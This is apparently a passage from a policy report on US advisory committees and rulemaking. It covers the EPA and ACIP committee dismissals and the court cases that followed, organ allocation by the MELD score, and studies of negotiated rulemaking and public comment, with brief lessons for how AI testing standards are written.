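Two courts then rejected the ban. In February 2020 a federal judge in New York ruled that the EPA had not given a reasoned explanation for it. In April the appeals court in Washington agreed with other challengers that the agency had not justified its departure from federal ethics rules, which generally let grant-holders serve. The EPA dropped the ban that year, but by then the reshaped clean air committee had advised on one of the agency's most important standards.

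### The dismissals of 2021 and 2025

In March 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA administrator, dismissed every member of both committees. He said a reset would restore scientific integrity after his predecessors' interference, and when he named the new members, he promised "the highest standard of scientific integrity", according to EPA. GAO's findings and the court rulings partly supported his complaint. They were reasons to fix the appointment process, but they did not show that each member was unfit.

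Two of the dismissed advisers, Tony Cox and Stanley Young, sued over the balance of the new committees. A federal district court rejected the challenge, according to Malone and Malone's *ACIP Goes Back to Court*.

The Trump administration dismissed both committees again in January 2025, days after taking office and before its EPA administrator, Lee Zeldin, had arrived (E&E News' *Zeldin rebuilds Science Advisory Board*). EPA said the purpose was to "reverse the politicization" of the committees under Biden, much the same accusation the Biden administration had made against its predecessor.

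The clean air committee then had no members for over a year. EPA named seven in March 2026, with Cox as chair and Young among the others (*Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members*, 2026). Two work for state environmental agencies, which Zeldin said would give states a stronger voice, and two work for manufacturers, the steelmaker Nucor and Orion Engineered Carbons. None is an academic researcher, although many academics were nominated (Reilly and Guillén, *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel*, 2026). By contrast, 21 of the 37 members of the new Science Advisory Board come from academia and five from industry (Bloomberg Tax, *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board*, 2026).

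### The limit on fine particles

Fine particles, or soot, are less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to travel deep into the lungs. The EPA sets annual and 24-hour limits on their average concentration, in micrograms per cubic metre of air. Its review of these limits shows how much the choice of advisers can matter, because two groups looked at the same evidence within weeks of each other.

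The clean air committee normally works with a larger panel of specialists in the pollutant under review. In October 2018 Andrew Wheeler, then acting administrator, disbanded the fine-particle panel, saying he wanted to finish the review by the end of 2020. The following April the committee told him it lacked some of the necessary expertise and asked him to bring back the panel or appoint a similar one. Instead, he gave the committee a pool of consultants it could question in writing. Most of the former panel met anyway in October 2019, hosted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

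| Date | Who | Annual limit | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | EPA decision | 12 | 35 |
| October 2019 | Dismissed panel's advice | 8 to 10 | 25 to 30 |
| December 2019 | Official committee's advice | Split: some for keeping 12, others for a lower limit | 35 |
| December 2020 | EPA decision | 12 | 35 |
| March 2022 | New committee's advice | Majority 8 to 10, minority 10 to 11 | Majority 25 to 30, minority 35 |
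| February 2024 | EPA decision | 9 | 35 |

The 2019 comparison is the most informative. Much of the evidence came from epidemiology, and the panel had several epidemiologists while the committee had none, which is a good reason to trust the panel's advice more. But the panel's members had just lost their positions, and an advocacy group was hosting them, so they were not disinterested either.

In 2022 the new committee unanimously found the annual limit of 12 inadequate. *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026) gives the majority's and minority's ranges. The majority's range matched the dismissed panel's, but this was not fully independent confirmation, because the committee's new chair, Lianne Sheppard, had belonged to that panel and further studies had come out in the meantime.

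Regan followed only part of his own appointees' advice. His annual limit of 9 fell within the majority's range, but he sided with the minority in leaving the 24-hour limit at 35. The EPA expected the tighter annual limit to prevent 4,500 premature deaths, according to AP (2026). If that estimate is roughly right, keeping the old limit in 2020 did serious harm, because it delayed the change by more than three years.

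The limit of 9 is still in force and has outlasted the committee that recommended it. In 2025 the EPA, under Zeldin, asked the appeals court in Washington to strike down the agency's own rule, arguing among other things that it should have considered costs. The court unanimously refused on 26 June 2026. The EPA has yet to designate the areas that violate the standard, which Jones reports it must do in 2027. Lawrence (2026) noted in *EPA's tougher soot standard upheld in court* that litigation over putting the standard into effect was continuing.

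To weaken the limit, Zeldin would now have to go through a new review, with advice from Cox's committee. Cox also chaired the committee that split in 2019. Borst (2026) reports in *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits* that two non-profits are reassembling former clean air advisers outside the government, as in 2019.

### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends which vaccines Americans should get and when. The director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of HHS, can adopt, change or reject the committee's advice. Most private insurers must cover the vaccines ACIP recommends, so its votes affect what patients pay.

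On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the federal vaccine advisory committee. He cited their financial ties to drug companies, according to tdefender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*. Such ties can be a problem, but agencies normally deal with them member by member, through disclosure and exclusion from particular votes.

Kennedy announced the first new members two days later and added others in September and January. Appointments had previously taken about two years and involved an open call, letters of recommendation and a steering committee review. Kennedy also removed representatives of medical societies from the working groups that study the evidence before the committee votes.

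The new committee voted for three changes that the CDC then adopted. In June 2025 it recommended against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a preservative. In September it voted to replace the routine recommendation for Covid vaccines with a decision by each patient and doctor. In December it voted 8 to 3 to do the same for hepatitis B vaccination of babies whose mothers have tested negative, including the dose at birth.

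Officials sometimes acted without the committee's advice, even after choosing its members. In May 2025 Kennedy had changed Covid recommendations without consulting the old committee. On 5 January 2026 the CDC's acting director cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 without consulting the new one.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025. On 16 March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy suspended the January schedule, 13 appointments and all the new committee's votes in his *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The order is temporary while the case continues, and Murphy called whether the plaintiffs would suffer irreparable harm a close question.

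The government appealed only the suspension of the appointments. At the hearing on 6 October, the chief appeals judge said it was hard to know what harm the suspension was meant to address (Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The court had not ruled by 10 November (thevaccinecourt (2026), in *Has a mRNA Influenza vaccine entered the NVICP?*), and there was no sign of a decision by early December. A group of states has brought a similar case.

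ACIP has not met in 2026. As a result, private insurers don't have to cover Moderna's new flu vaccine, which an FDA committee unanimously backed in June, and some patients have paid for it themselves (Money Talks News, *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*). The government blames the court order and says any new members would face another lawsuit, but the order doesn't forbid new appointments. Even Siri, a lawyer who opposes the ruling, argued in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that HHS could have named a new committee at any time. HHS invited nominations on 30 October, with a deadline of 31 December (Demasi, 2026, *Kennedy moves to rebuild ACIP*).

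### What "fairly balanced" means in court

Judges have long disagreed about whether they can enforce the Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirement that committees be balanced. In 1989 a consumer group complained that a federal committee on food safety had no consumer advocates. Of the three appeals judges in Washington who heard the case, one thought the committee was balanced enough, one thought the question was not for a court to decide, and one would have sided with the group. In 2008 the federal appeals court for the western states held that the Act gave it no workable standard for deciding which viewpoints a trade committee needed.

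The appeals court in Boston took a different view in 2020, in another challenge to Pruitt's ban. It held that an agency can balance a committee's membership in many ways, but that a court can review whether the balance it chose is fair given the committee's work. That ruling bound Murphy. He began with ACIP's charter, which calls for expertise in vaccines or immunisation. He found that at most six of the 15 members in March seemed to have meaningful experience with vaccines. The rest included a psychiatrist and a cardiologist whose distinction in their own fields he did not dispute.

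On Murphy's reading, a committee of non-experts cannot balance the views within a field, because its members don't represent views from that field. A judge can apply this standard more easily than counting supporters and opponents of a policy, and it would also suit an AI committee. An AI panel on biological weapons tests with no biologists would fail the standard, whatever its members thought of regulation.

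The weakness is that a judge has to decide who counts as an expert. Murphy gave little weight to one member's two recent papers on vaccines and to another's early work on mRNA technology, about thirty years earlier. The government had given Murphy little beyond the short biographies on the committee's website, and he acknowledged that fuller evidence might change his assessment.

On appeal, government lawyers Woodward and Zorn (2026) argue in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* that courts cannot review such appointments. They contend that courts can review only final agency actions, and that an appointment to an advisory body is not one because nothing changes until the CDC director adopts a recommendation. They say the 2020 case was different because it concerned a written rule that excluded a whole class of scientists. If they win, an official could avoid review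 by appointing people one at a time without writing down a policy.

### What a court can order

Judges have used several remedies for an unbalanced committee. In 2019 a judge in Montana barred the Interior Department from relying on the recommendations of a committee on mining and drilling royalties. In 2020 another judge found that a policing commission made up entirely of law enforcement officials had broken the Act, and required its report to carry a notice saying so. Murphy could do more because ACIP's votes had legal effects that he could suspend.

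The government had asked the judge to suspend only as many members as necessary to restore the committee's balance, but he thought this would amount to selecting a committee by veto. He considered the whole appointment process tainted, so he suspended all 13 members whose appointments the plaintiffs had challenged in their motion, including four whose expertise he had not faulted. The ruling restored the old vaccine schedule but didn't return any of the 17 dismissed advisers to their seats.

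### Which safeguards worked

Advisers at both agencies had fixed terms, but officials dismissed them early. Fixed terms would protect advisers only if the law limited the grounds for removal. It does not do so for these committees, so that safeguard remains untested. Officials can also wait for terms to run out. The EPA's committee on children's health has been empty since February 2026, when its members' terms ended without successors, according to *Former CHPAC members urge EPA to restore Children’s Health Protection Advisory Committee* (2026).

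Taking nominations from outside the agency worked little better. The EPA invited the public to nominate clean air advisers in 2025, and Zeldin passed over all the academics. ACIP's older process was more demanding, but it rested mainly on the agency's own policies, and Kennedy ignored it. Letting an outside body choose some of the members might work better, but neither agency has tried it. California's proposed Board of Frontier Models would have tested this approach for AI, with the governor and the legislature each filling some of the seats.

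The record better supports requiring officials to publish their reasons. Pruitt's ban failed because the EPA had not justified it, and Murphy relied partly on Kennedy's failure to explain why he had abandoned the usual process. The Clean Air Act also requires the EPA to explain departures from its committee's advice, which lets outsiders compare what the committee recommended with what the EPA did. But this safeguard works slowly, officials can learn to write better reasons, and it did not prevent the mass dismissals of 2021 or 2025.

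Courts also need a standard to judge appointments against. Murphy relied heavily on ACIP's membership balance plan, which sets out the expertise the committee needs and how the agency will find it. Federal regulations required such plans until December 2025, when GSA dropped the requirement. A new AI committee might therefore have no plan. Unless its charter or a statute specified the expertise it needed, critics would find it much harder to show that an official had appointed the wrong people.

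## Committees that write the rules: organ allocation and negotiated rulemaking

Advisers at the EPA and the CDC can only recommend a policy, but in two other US systems, the groups that a rule affects write the draft themselves. Transplant hospitals, patients and donor families help set the rules for allocating donated organs. Federal agencies have also occasionally used negotiated rulemaking, in which they ask rival groups to agree on a regulation before publishing it. Researchers have compared deaths and survival before and after a change in organ allocation, and have measured how long negotiated regulations took and how often they were challenged in court.

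### The transplant network

Congress gave the job of writing allocation rules to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, whose members are transplant centres, tissue-matching laboratories and the organisations that recover organs from donors. David Weimer, a political economist who has studied the network for more than twenty years, argues in *Negotiating Values* (2025) that handing over these life-and-death decisions helped legislators avoid blame from constituents who wanted more favourable rules. It also brought in practitioners' tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing a job and find hard to write down.

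A committee for each organ drafts the rules. It meets in public, publishes its proposals, and consults other committees that look after the interests of children and minority patients. It also takes written comments and holds regional meetings before the board votes.

Federal regulations reserve about half the board's seats for transplant surgeons and physicians, and at least a quarter for patients, donors and their families. According to FindLaw's text of the regulations, members in the patient and donor seats may not work for transplant centres or other parts of the industry, though the board can waive this for up to half of them. The board elected in 2025 has 34 members, 14 of whom have been transplant patients or donors or are related to one, according to the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the HHS agency that oversees the network.

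The committees also have unusually good data. A national registry follows nearly every transplant candidate over time, including those who never receive an organ. A committee can use it to estimate who would gain or lose from a new rule, and later to check what the rule actually did.

### Ranking liver patients by urgency

Before 2002, a liver patient's priority depended on location, waiting time and a rough grading of illness, which relied partly on doctors' judgments of symptoms such as confusion. The network replaced the grading, and most of the weight given to waiting time, with the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD. Researchers first described the score in 2000 for patients undergoing a liver procedure other than transplant, and a 2001 study confirmed that it predicted death within three months, according to *The Impact of the MELD Score on Liver Transplant Allocation and Results*.

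The score uses three blood tests. Creatinine rises as the kidneys fail, bilirubin builds up when the liver can't clear it, and the INR shows how slowly the blood clots. The 2002 formula was:

> Score = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 6.43

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, so doubling a patient's bilirubin adds about 2.6 points whatever the starting level. Two invented patients show how the ranking works:

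| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the list | Two years | Two weeks |
| Creatinine (mg/dl) | 1.0, adds 0 points | 2.0, adds 6.6 |
| Bilirubin (mg/dl) | 3.0, adds 4.2 | 8.0, adds 7.9 |
| INR | 1.5, adds 4.5 | 2.0, adds 7.8 |
| Fixed amount | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Score | 15 | 29 |

If both live in the same area and have the same blood type, B now comes first. Under the old rules, A's two years on the list could have counted for more.

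Waiting-list deaths in the United States fell by 3.5% after the change, according to *The Impact of the Introduction of MELD*, a Brazilian study that summarises the American result. Early survival after a transplant stayed the same, although recipients were sicker.

European results are mixed. *Experience Since MELD Implementation* reports that waiting-list mortality at one European centre fell from 18% in the year before the score was introduced to 10% in the year after. But *The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival* found no significant drop in waiting-list deaths in the German data. At the German centre it studied, five-year survival after a transplant fell from 79.9% for patients treated in 2005 to 60.3% for those treated in 2012. Organs were becoming scarcer in Germany, so patients were sicker by the time they received one. The score also measures only how urgently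 a patient needs a liver, not how long the patient is likely to live with it.

Before-and-after comparisons can't separate the effect of the new rule from that of other changes, such as better care or a larger supply of organs. Once waiting time mattered less, doctors also had less reason to register patients early, and a list with fewer healthier patients has a higher death rate even if the rule saves lives. On the other hand, hospitals take patients off the list when they become too ill for surgery, so a count of deaths on the list misses some of them. The American evidence still suggests that the score helped the sickest patients with little reduction in early survival, though the benefit was probably modest.

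### Shared data and repeated revision

A score based on blood tests is easy to check and revise. The network added sodium to the formula in 2016. In 2023 it added the patient's sex and albumin, a blood protein, partly because creatinine, which the formula already used, understates kidney disease in women and had given them lower scores than equally ill men.

Weimer tracked a larger revision that the network announced in 2018. By then its rules sorted kidney patients into 132 categories and liver patients into 367, and small differences between patients could matter a lot. For example, the 20% of kidney patients with the longest predicted survival had first claim on the best 20% of kidneys, so someone just outside that group had much worse access than someone just inside it. The network decided to replace the categories with a single score for each patient, a weighted combination of factors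 such as urgency and expected survival.

Choosing the weights required both evidence and value judgments. Weimer observed more than 100 committee meetings between 2021 and 2023 to see how members handled both. The network surveyed transplant professionals and the public on how much each factor should count. For organs considered later, committees heavily used software from MIT researchers that searched for the best combination of weights. Members discussed values openly but could not separate them from predictions of what each set of weights would do. The registry let people who disagreed about fairness work from the same facts.

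By the end of 2023, the network had finished the new system for lungs and nearly finished it for kidneys. It has since revised the lung score to reduce the distance that organs travel, according to a spring 2026 update from HRSA.

Weimer was impressed by how the committees combined expertise with explicit choices about values. But his observations can't show that the committees did better than a government agency would have with the same registry, because no agency was writing rules for the same organs.

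### Local interests and a faulty kidney measure

The network's members also have a stake in its rules. It grew out of voluntary sharing among transplant centres, and for years it generally offered an organ first to patients near the donor, then to the region and then to the whole country. This favoured hospitals in areas with many donors, even when sicker patients were waiting elsewhere. The network slowly reduced local priority from the 1990s onwards. In November 2017 a lung patient in New York sued, and within days the network replaced the local areas for lungs with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor hospital. Weimer also notes that the system gives a lot of influence to organisations that contributed to another problem, the large number of declined organ offers.

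The network had good data but still used a bad measure. Kidney patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time once their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. A widely used equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. A Black patient whose result would otherwise have been 18 therefore scored 20.9 and could not start building up time until the disease got worse.

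Outside researchers had devised the equation, but the network accepted its results for years. In 2022 the network banned race-based estimates, as its committee on minority patients had proposed, and then told hospitals to restore the lost waiting time. By March 2024 more than 14,000 Black patients had received credit for an average of about two years. The registry was probably little help in spotting the error, because the faulty estimate determined when a patient's waiting time began.

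### The reforms since 2023

In 2023 HRSA began to overhaul the network, and Congress changed the law to let several organisations run it. The United Network for Organ Sharing, a non-profit contractor, had run it since 1986. According to HRSA's *Strengthening Oversight to Improve Patient Outcomes*, the network's board had also been the contractor's corporate board for forty years, so the same people oversaw the contract and the company carrying it out. HRSA has now separated the two boards. The version of the statute on congress.wiki requires separate awards for operating the network and supporting its board.

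Eight patient representatives resigned from the board in April 2025, during the changeover. AOPO (2025), the association of organ procurement organisations, said the representatives did not feel heard or valued by HRSA's leaders. The law firm Hall Render attributed the resignations to the board's lack of concern for patients' views. HRSA oversees AOPO's members, so they had some reason to blame it. Either way, the resignations show that reserved seats don't guarantee influence. HRSA later announced eight replacements.

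The reforms were still at an early stage in 2026, and it is too early to tell whether they have helped patients. In April the board extended its president's and vice president's terms by a year, citing changes of contractor and interruptions in funding, according to HRSA. A proposed rule would let the health secretary directly enforce the network's critical policies for the first time (HRSA, 2026). HRSA also took comments until 5 October on collecting information to identify conflicts of interest among the network's leaders.

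### Negotiating a regulation before publishing it

In negotiated rulemaking, an agency forms a committee of regulated companies, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff. The committee meets in public and tries to agree on a draft. Consensus means unanimity unless all members accept a looser definition. The agency normally publishes the agreed text as its proposed rule and then goes through ordinary notice and comment. The agreement does not bind the agency, as the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* explains.

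Congress endorsed negotiated rulemaking in 1990, hoping for faster rules and fewer lawsuits, but agencies have rarely used it. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, counted 35 completed negotiated rules between 1983 and 1996, or 0.07% of all final federal rules.

Talks over air pollution at the Grand Canyon led to a larger emissions cut than the EPA had proposed, although a committee that needs everyone's agreement may settle for a weak text. The agency's proposal would have required a power plant to cut its sulphur emissions by 70%, measured over 30-day periods. Environmental groups wanted 90%, measured over three hours. After two months of talks, the groups and the plant's owners agreed on 90%, measured over a full year, which gave the owners more freedom over when to make the cut. These talks took place outside the 1990 law and after the EPA had published a proposal, so they are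 not a typical case.

### Time and lawsuits

Coglianese compared the EPA's 12 completed negotiated rules with its conventional ones:

| | Negotiated | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to a final rule | 1,013 days | 1,108 days |
| Share challenged in court | 50% (six of 12) | 26% of all rules; 35% of significant rules under two major laws |

An earlier study had found that negotiation saved 11 months, but it included only four negotiated rules, which turned out to be unusually quick. Three more of the EPA's negotiated rules were unfinished at the end of 1996. If the EPA had completed them then, the average time for its negotiated rules would have risen to 1,129 days and the saving would have disappeared.

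The lawsuit figures contradicted a popular belief that companies and campaigners challenged 80% of EPA rules. Coglianese traced that number to speeches by a former head of the agency and found no analysis behind it. But 12 rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each had a 35% chance of a challenge, six or more would end up in court about one time in five.

Some of the lawsuits came from groups that had no seat on the committee. A negotiated rule on cleaner petrol, which one trade publication had called nearly "litigation-proof", made tanker companies liable if the fuel they carried did not meet the standard. Their trade association, which had not been on the committee, sued, and the EPA agreed to revise the rule. Oil companies and their trade association also sued, although the industry had taken part in the talks.

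Philip Harter, an early advocate of negotiated rulemaking, objected that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and had counted an abandoned negotiation as complete. By Harter's calculation, negotiation cut the EPA's rulemaking time by about 32%. He also argued that none of the lawsuits concerned a rule that reflected the committee's agreement. That is hard to reconcile with Coglianese's account of a rule on wood furniture coatings, in which the committee agreed to list certain chemicals as a potential concern and chemical trade associations that had not taken part sued over the list.

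The dispute over dates is harder to settle because it depends on when a rulemaking begins. Coglianese measured from the agency's announcement of the negotiation, which left out up to four months of preparation and so made negotiation look faster. *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (Coglianese 2001), his reply to Harter, added that there was still no credible evidence that negotiated rules were better.

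### What participants thought

Cornelius Kerwin and Laura Langbein interviewed just over 100 participants in eight negotiated EPA rules and about 50 in six conventional ones, asking each person only about the rule they had taken part in. Freeman and Langbein (2000) report in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* that participants in negotiations were more satisfied with both the process and the final rule. They were also more likely to mention learning about the technical details, the issues or other parties' positions (62%, compared with 17% in conventional rulemaking). Similar shares of the two groups, 48% and 44%, thought some party had too much influence.

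These results are better evidence of legitimacy than of quality, because people may like a rule they helped write or that favours them. The sample also leaned toward successful negotiations. Coglianese pointed out that seven of the eight reached consensus and only six interviewees came from the one that failed.

Smaller groups had a harder time negotiating. Environmental groups reported spending half of their available resources on a negotiation, compared with an average of 26%, though the differences between types of group were not statistically significant. None of their representatives said they had all the information they needed, while business representatives often said they did. About 41% of environmental participants thought they had little or no influence on the proposed rule, compared with 8% of general business participants.

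Freeman and Langbein found a similar gap in conventional rulemaking and concluded that negotiation did not make it worse. In *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation* (2002), Langbein again found inequality in both processes but concluded that negotiated rules may have more unequal outcomes.

### What made the results measurable

The liver score predicted whether a patient would die within three months, an unambiguous outcome that let the committee soon check its predictions. AI test results can rarely be checked this way. A model's score on biology questions is supposed to indicate whether it could help someone make a weapon, but very few people try to make one, and those who do hide it. Tests of cyber abilities would be easier to check, because attacks are frequent and investigators can sometimes find out which tools the attackers used.

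The transplant registry also includes patients who never got an organ, so researchers know how many people were at risk as well as how many died. California and New York are starting to collect incident reports from AI developers, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from these reports without figures on how much people use each model.

The new liver rule took effect on a known date and applied to every transplant centre. But most AI testing guidance is voluntary, so a developer may adopt it late, in part or not at all. New models also appear so often that a fall in incidents after a new standard might reflect better models rather than the standard.

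A laboratory that still has access to a model can run the draft and final versions of a test on it and compare the results, which would show whether consultation had changed what the test detects. Organ allocation doesn't allow this comparison, because a hospital can't give a transplanted liver to a different patient to compare the outcomes.

Ways of writing standards are hard to compare because the samples are small. Coglianese compared 12 negotiated rules with a much larger number of conventional ones, and 12 were too few to rule out chance. NIST could randomly assign half of its AI drafts to mixed drafting groups and write the rest itself, but at about four drafts a year, it would need six years to produce 12 of each. By then, developers would have replaced the models that the first drafts covered.

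## Public comment on US rules for air pollution and banking

Most US regulations go through notice and comment, not negotiation. Agencies keep the comments and sometimes log their meetings, so researchers can work with much larger samples than Coglianese's 12 negotiated rules. Two well-studied sets of rules are the EPA's limits on toxic air pollution and the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. In both cases, businesses had far more contact with the agencies than anyone else did, and much of it came before there was a draft to comment on.

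### Ninety rules on toxic air pollution

In 1990 Congress told the EPA to limit toxic emissions one industry at a time. For boat builders, coke ovens and many others, the agency had to find the lowest-polluting plants and use their performance to set a numerical limit for the rest.

In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) studied 90 of these rules, issued between 1994 and 2009. Law students classified the contacts in the EPA's records and the significant changes the agency reported making between the draft and final rules.

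| Average per rule | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the draft | 84 | 0.7 |
| Comments on the draft | 35 | 2.4 |
| Share of all comments | 81% | 4% |

Companies also exchanged an average of 86 messages per rule with the EPA about its formal requests for information. Public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules, while industry commented on all of them.

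Public interest groups did affect the timing of the rules. Courts ordered the EPA to issue 66 of the 90 rules after lawsuits over missed deadlines, and these groups probably brought nearly all of the suits, which cost little to bring and usually succeed. But a deadline doesn't affect what a rule requires, and Wagner and colleagues suspected that the hurry made the EPA depend even more on companies for information.

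Commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA made changes in response to 13 of them. Of the significant changes, 83% weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement. The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

The evidence on contacts is stronger than the evidence on changes. The researchers assumed that industry had asked for every weakening change, and they couldn't reliably separate large changes from small ones. The students also often disagreed about how to classify a change. On changes that favoured public interest groups, their reliability score fell to 0.36, below the researchers' benchmark of 0.75. Weakening a rule can also improve it, for example if the EPA drops a monitoring requirement that no plant could meet.

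Other agencies' rules show a smaller gap. Yackee and Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) covered ten rules at each of four agencies. Business supplied over 57% of the comments and public interest groups 6%, with another 22% from other non-governmental organisations, according to Wagner and colleagues. Business comments also predicted changes to the rules better than other comments did. (Wagner and colleagues count the EPA among the four agencies, but a later paper with Susan Webb Yackee as a co-author describes the rules as transport and labour regulations.)

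### Before there is a draft

An agency makes many of its largest choices while its staff are still drafting a rule. One corporate official told Coglianese that his team had spent about nine months producing a 300-page document, including a proposed regulation and technical data, before the EPA had really started work. He thought the document had a tremendous impact. A group that first sees the rule during the comment period has to argue against a design that others helped choose.

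A banking rule shows how durable such a design can be. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to keep the fees that banks earn on debit card payments reasonable. *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober, 2020) describes several ways the Fed's staff could have done this, such as writing standards for the card networks to apply themselves. Instead, the staff surveyed 131 banks and proposed a cap of 12 cents per transaction, the median bank's cost.

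Several of the Fed's governors were uneasy about setting prices. The Fed received about 11,000 comments, Congress held hearings, and a repeal bill nearly passed the Senate. The comments and political pressure nearly doubled the cap, to a final level of about 21 cents (the cost at the 80th percentile of the same survey), but the rule still capped prices. Three of the staff working on the rule attended over half of the meetings with outsiders during drafting, while Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, attended one.

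Some businesses were also shut out at this stage. Small banks were exempt from the cap but feared it would become the market norm. *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, 2024) reports that, while drafting the rule, Fed officials met individually with several large banks but no small ones.

The Volcker Rule, another part of the Dodd-Frank Act, restricts banks' trading for their own profit and their investments in hedge funds. In *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, Krawiec (2013) examined the meeting logs of five agencies from July 2010 until the draft rule appeared in October 2011. Financial companies, their trade associations and their law firms accounted for 93% of the contacts. JPMorgan Chase alone had 27 contacts, compared with 31 for all the unions, public interest groups and others likely to favour a strict rule.

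These figures count each organisation at a meeting separately, so four unions seeing an official together count as four contacts. This makes the groups' access look better than it was, because they mostly came to shared meetings. The head of Goldman Sachs, by contrast, met the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) with no other company present. Outsiders know about these meetings only because the agencies published their logs, which the law did not require.

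Libgober used share prices to estimate what such access was worth. If a new rule is better for a bank than investors expected, the bank's shares should rise soon after the announcement. He found the exact release times of 52 proposed and 37 final Fed rules and focused on the hour after each release. Companies that had met officials before a proposal made unusual gains, worth tens of billions of dollars in total. They also did better than their most similar competitors, though by less. Companies that had commented gained when the final rule came out, but their closest competitors gained almost as much.

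This pattern suggests that a company can gain something for itself through meetings, while comments mostly lead to changes that benefit a whole industry. But companies may seek meetings on rules where they already expect to do well, and Libgober was cautious about claiming that the meetings caused the gains.

### Wealth and influence

Carpenter and colleagues, who include Libgober, Devin Judge-Lord and Susan Webb Yackee, collected all 264,709 comments on 239 Dodd-Frank rulemakings at seven agencies between 2010 and 2018. They matched 52,672 of the comments to 5,869 organisations whose wealth or political spending they could measure. Within each type, the organisations that commented were richer on average:

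| Average assets | Commented | Did not comment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profits | $98 million | $9 million |
| Credit unions | $675 million | $183 million |
| Industry associations | $9 million | $2 million |

About 12% of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, compared with 2% of credit unions and 0.2% of non-profits outside banking. Most non-profits have no reason to follow banking rules, so comparing similar institutions is more informative. Among institutions with about $1 billion in assets, a commercial bank had an estimated 29% chance of commenting, compared with 12% for a non-profit savings association.

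The researchers measured influence by looking for strings of at least ten words that appeared in a comment and in the final rule but not in the draft. Final rules repeated more words from the comments of richer banks and companies, though the pattern was less clear for non-profits. Each additional legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more repeated words, and ten additional financial terms with about one more. Non-profits with more volunteers had no more success than those with fewer.

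Repeated words are an imperfect sign of influence, because the published rule includes an explanation where the agency may restate an argument only to reject it. Long comments may also match more because they contain more citations and text. The researchers read the highest-scoring comments and found that many had led to real changes. One of the top five came from Occupy the SEC, an activist group whose members included former finance workers. The group persuaded the SEC to extend a restriction on banks' investments to cover their top employees' investments.

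The link between wealth and influence isn't settled even for financial rules. Steven Rashin, one of Carpenter's co-authors, earlier examined thousands of comments on SEC rules and found no correlation between an organisation's resources and its ability to get the rules changed.

### Useful information or pressure?

Libgober and Rashin (2023) point out in *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* that regulators don't stand for re-election, so they have less obvious reason than politicians to please the people who write to them. One explanation for the success of business comments is that they contain information an agency can use. If so, the apparent bias toward business would partly result from the comment process working as intended.

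Carpenter and colleagues found some support for this among publicly traded companies. Technical and legal language accounted for much of the link between a company's wealth and its success, while campaign donations and reported lobbying spending accounted for very little. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, a chapter of Judge-Lord's dissertation, offers similar evidence. In a sample of 182 rulemakings, local environmental justice groups and tribal governments were among the least likely to get what they asked for. Agencies were more likely to make substantive changes when public interest law organisations raised environmental justice concerns.

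Reported lobbying is a poor measure of pressure on agencies. In *Lawyers as Lobbyists*, Libgober and Carpenter (2024) found that exceptions in the disclosure law let many powerful advocates describe their work as lawyering and leave it unreported. Legal citations in comments are also ambiguous, because a commenter may cite the law to inform an agency or to warn it of a lawsuit. In *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, Holm and Goodwin (2025) describe research on organised interests that submitted enormous comments, seemingly to fill the record for later litigation.

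Krawiec found that letters from the same part of the financial industry made much the same arguments. This repetition is also hard to explain if agencies want only information, because officials needed to read each argument only once. Agreement between different kinds of commenter may mislead officials. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues studied federal rules from 2003 to 2016 and warned that policymakers may not know which non-profits receive grants from companies commenting on the same rule. An agency could then mistake one company's view for two independent ones.

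The information that companies provide probably explains a good part of their influence on technical rules, but these studies can't separate its effect from that of the threat of a lawsuit. An agency could learn more by hiding commenters' names from the staff who assess their arguments, then checking whether companies still had as much influence.

### Drafts written with the comments in mind

Agencies can predict many of the comments they will receive. In another 2020 article, *Strategic Proposals, Endogenous Comments, and Bias in Rulemaking*, Libgober argued that agencies draft rules with these comments in mind, and that outsiders decide whether to comment after seeing the draft. The number of comments and the changes to a draft are therefore unreliable signs of whom an agency favours.

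Suppose an agency wants to limit a pollutant to 10 units and expects companies to ask for 14. If it proposes 8 and then "concedes" 10, a researcher would record a victory for industry, although the agency got the limit it wanted. If it proposes 14 to avoid a fight, the companies would have no reason to comment, and the record would show no influence. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* raises the first possibility, that agencies "over-propose" on controversial rules to appear responsive.

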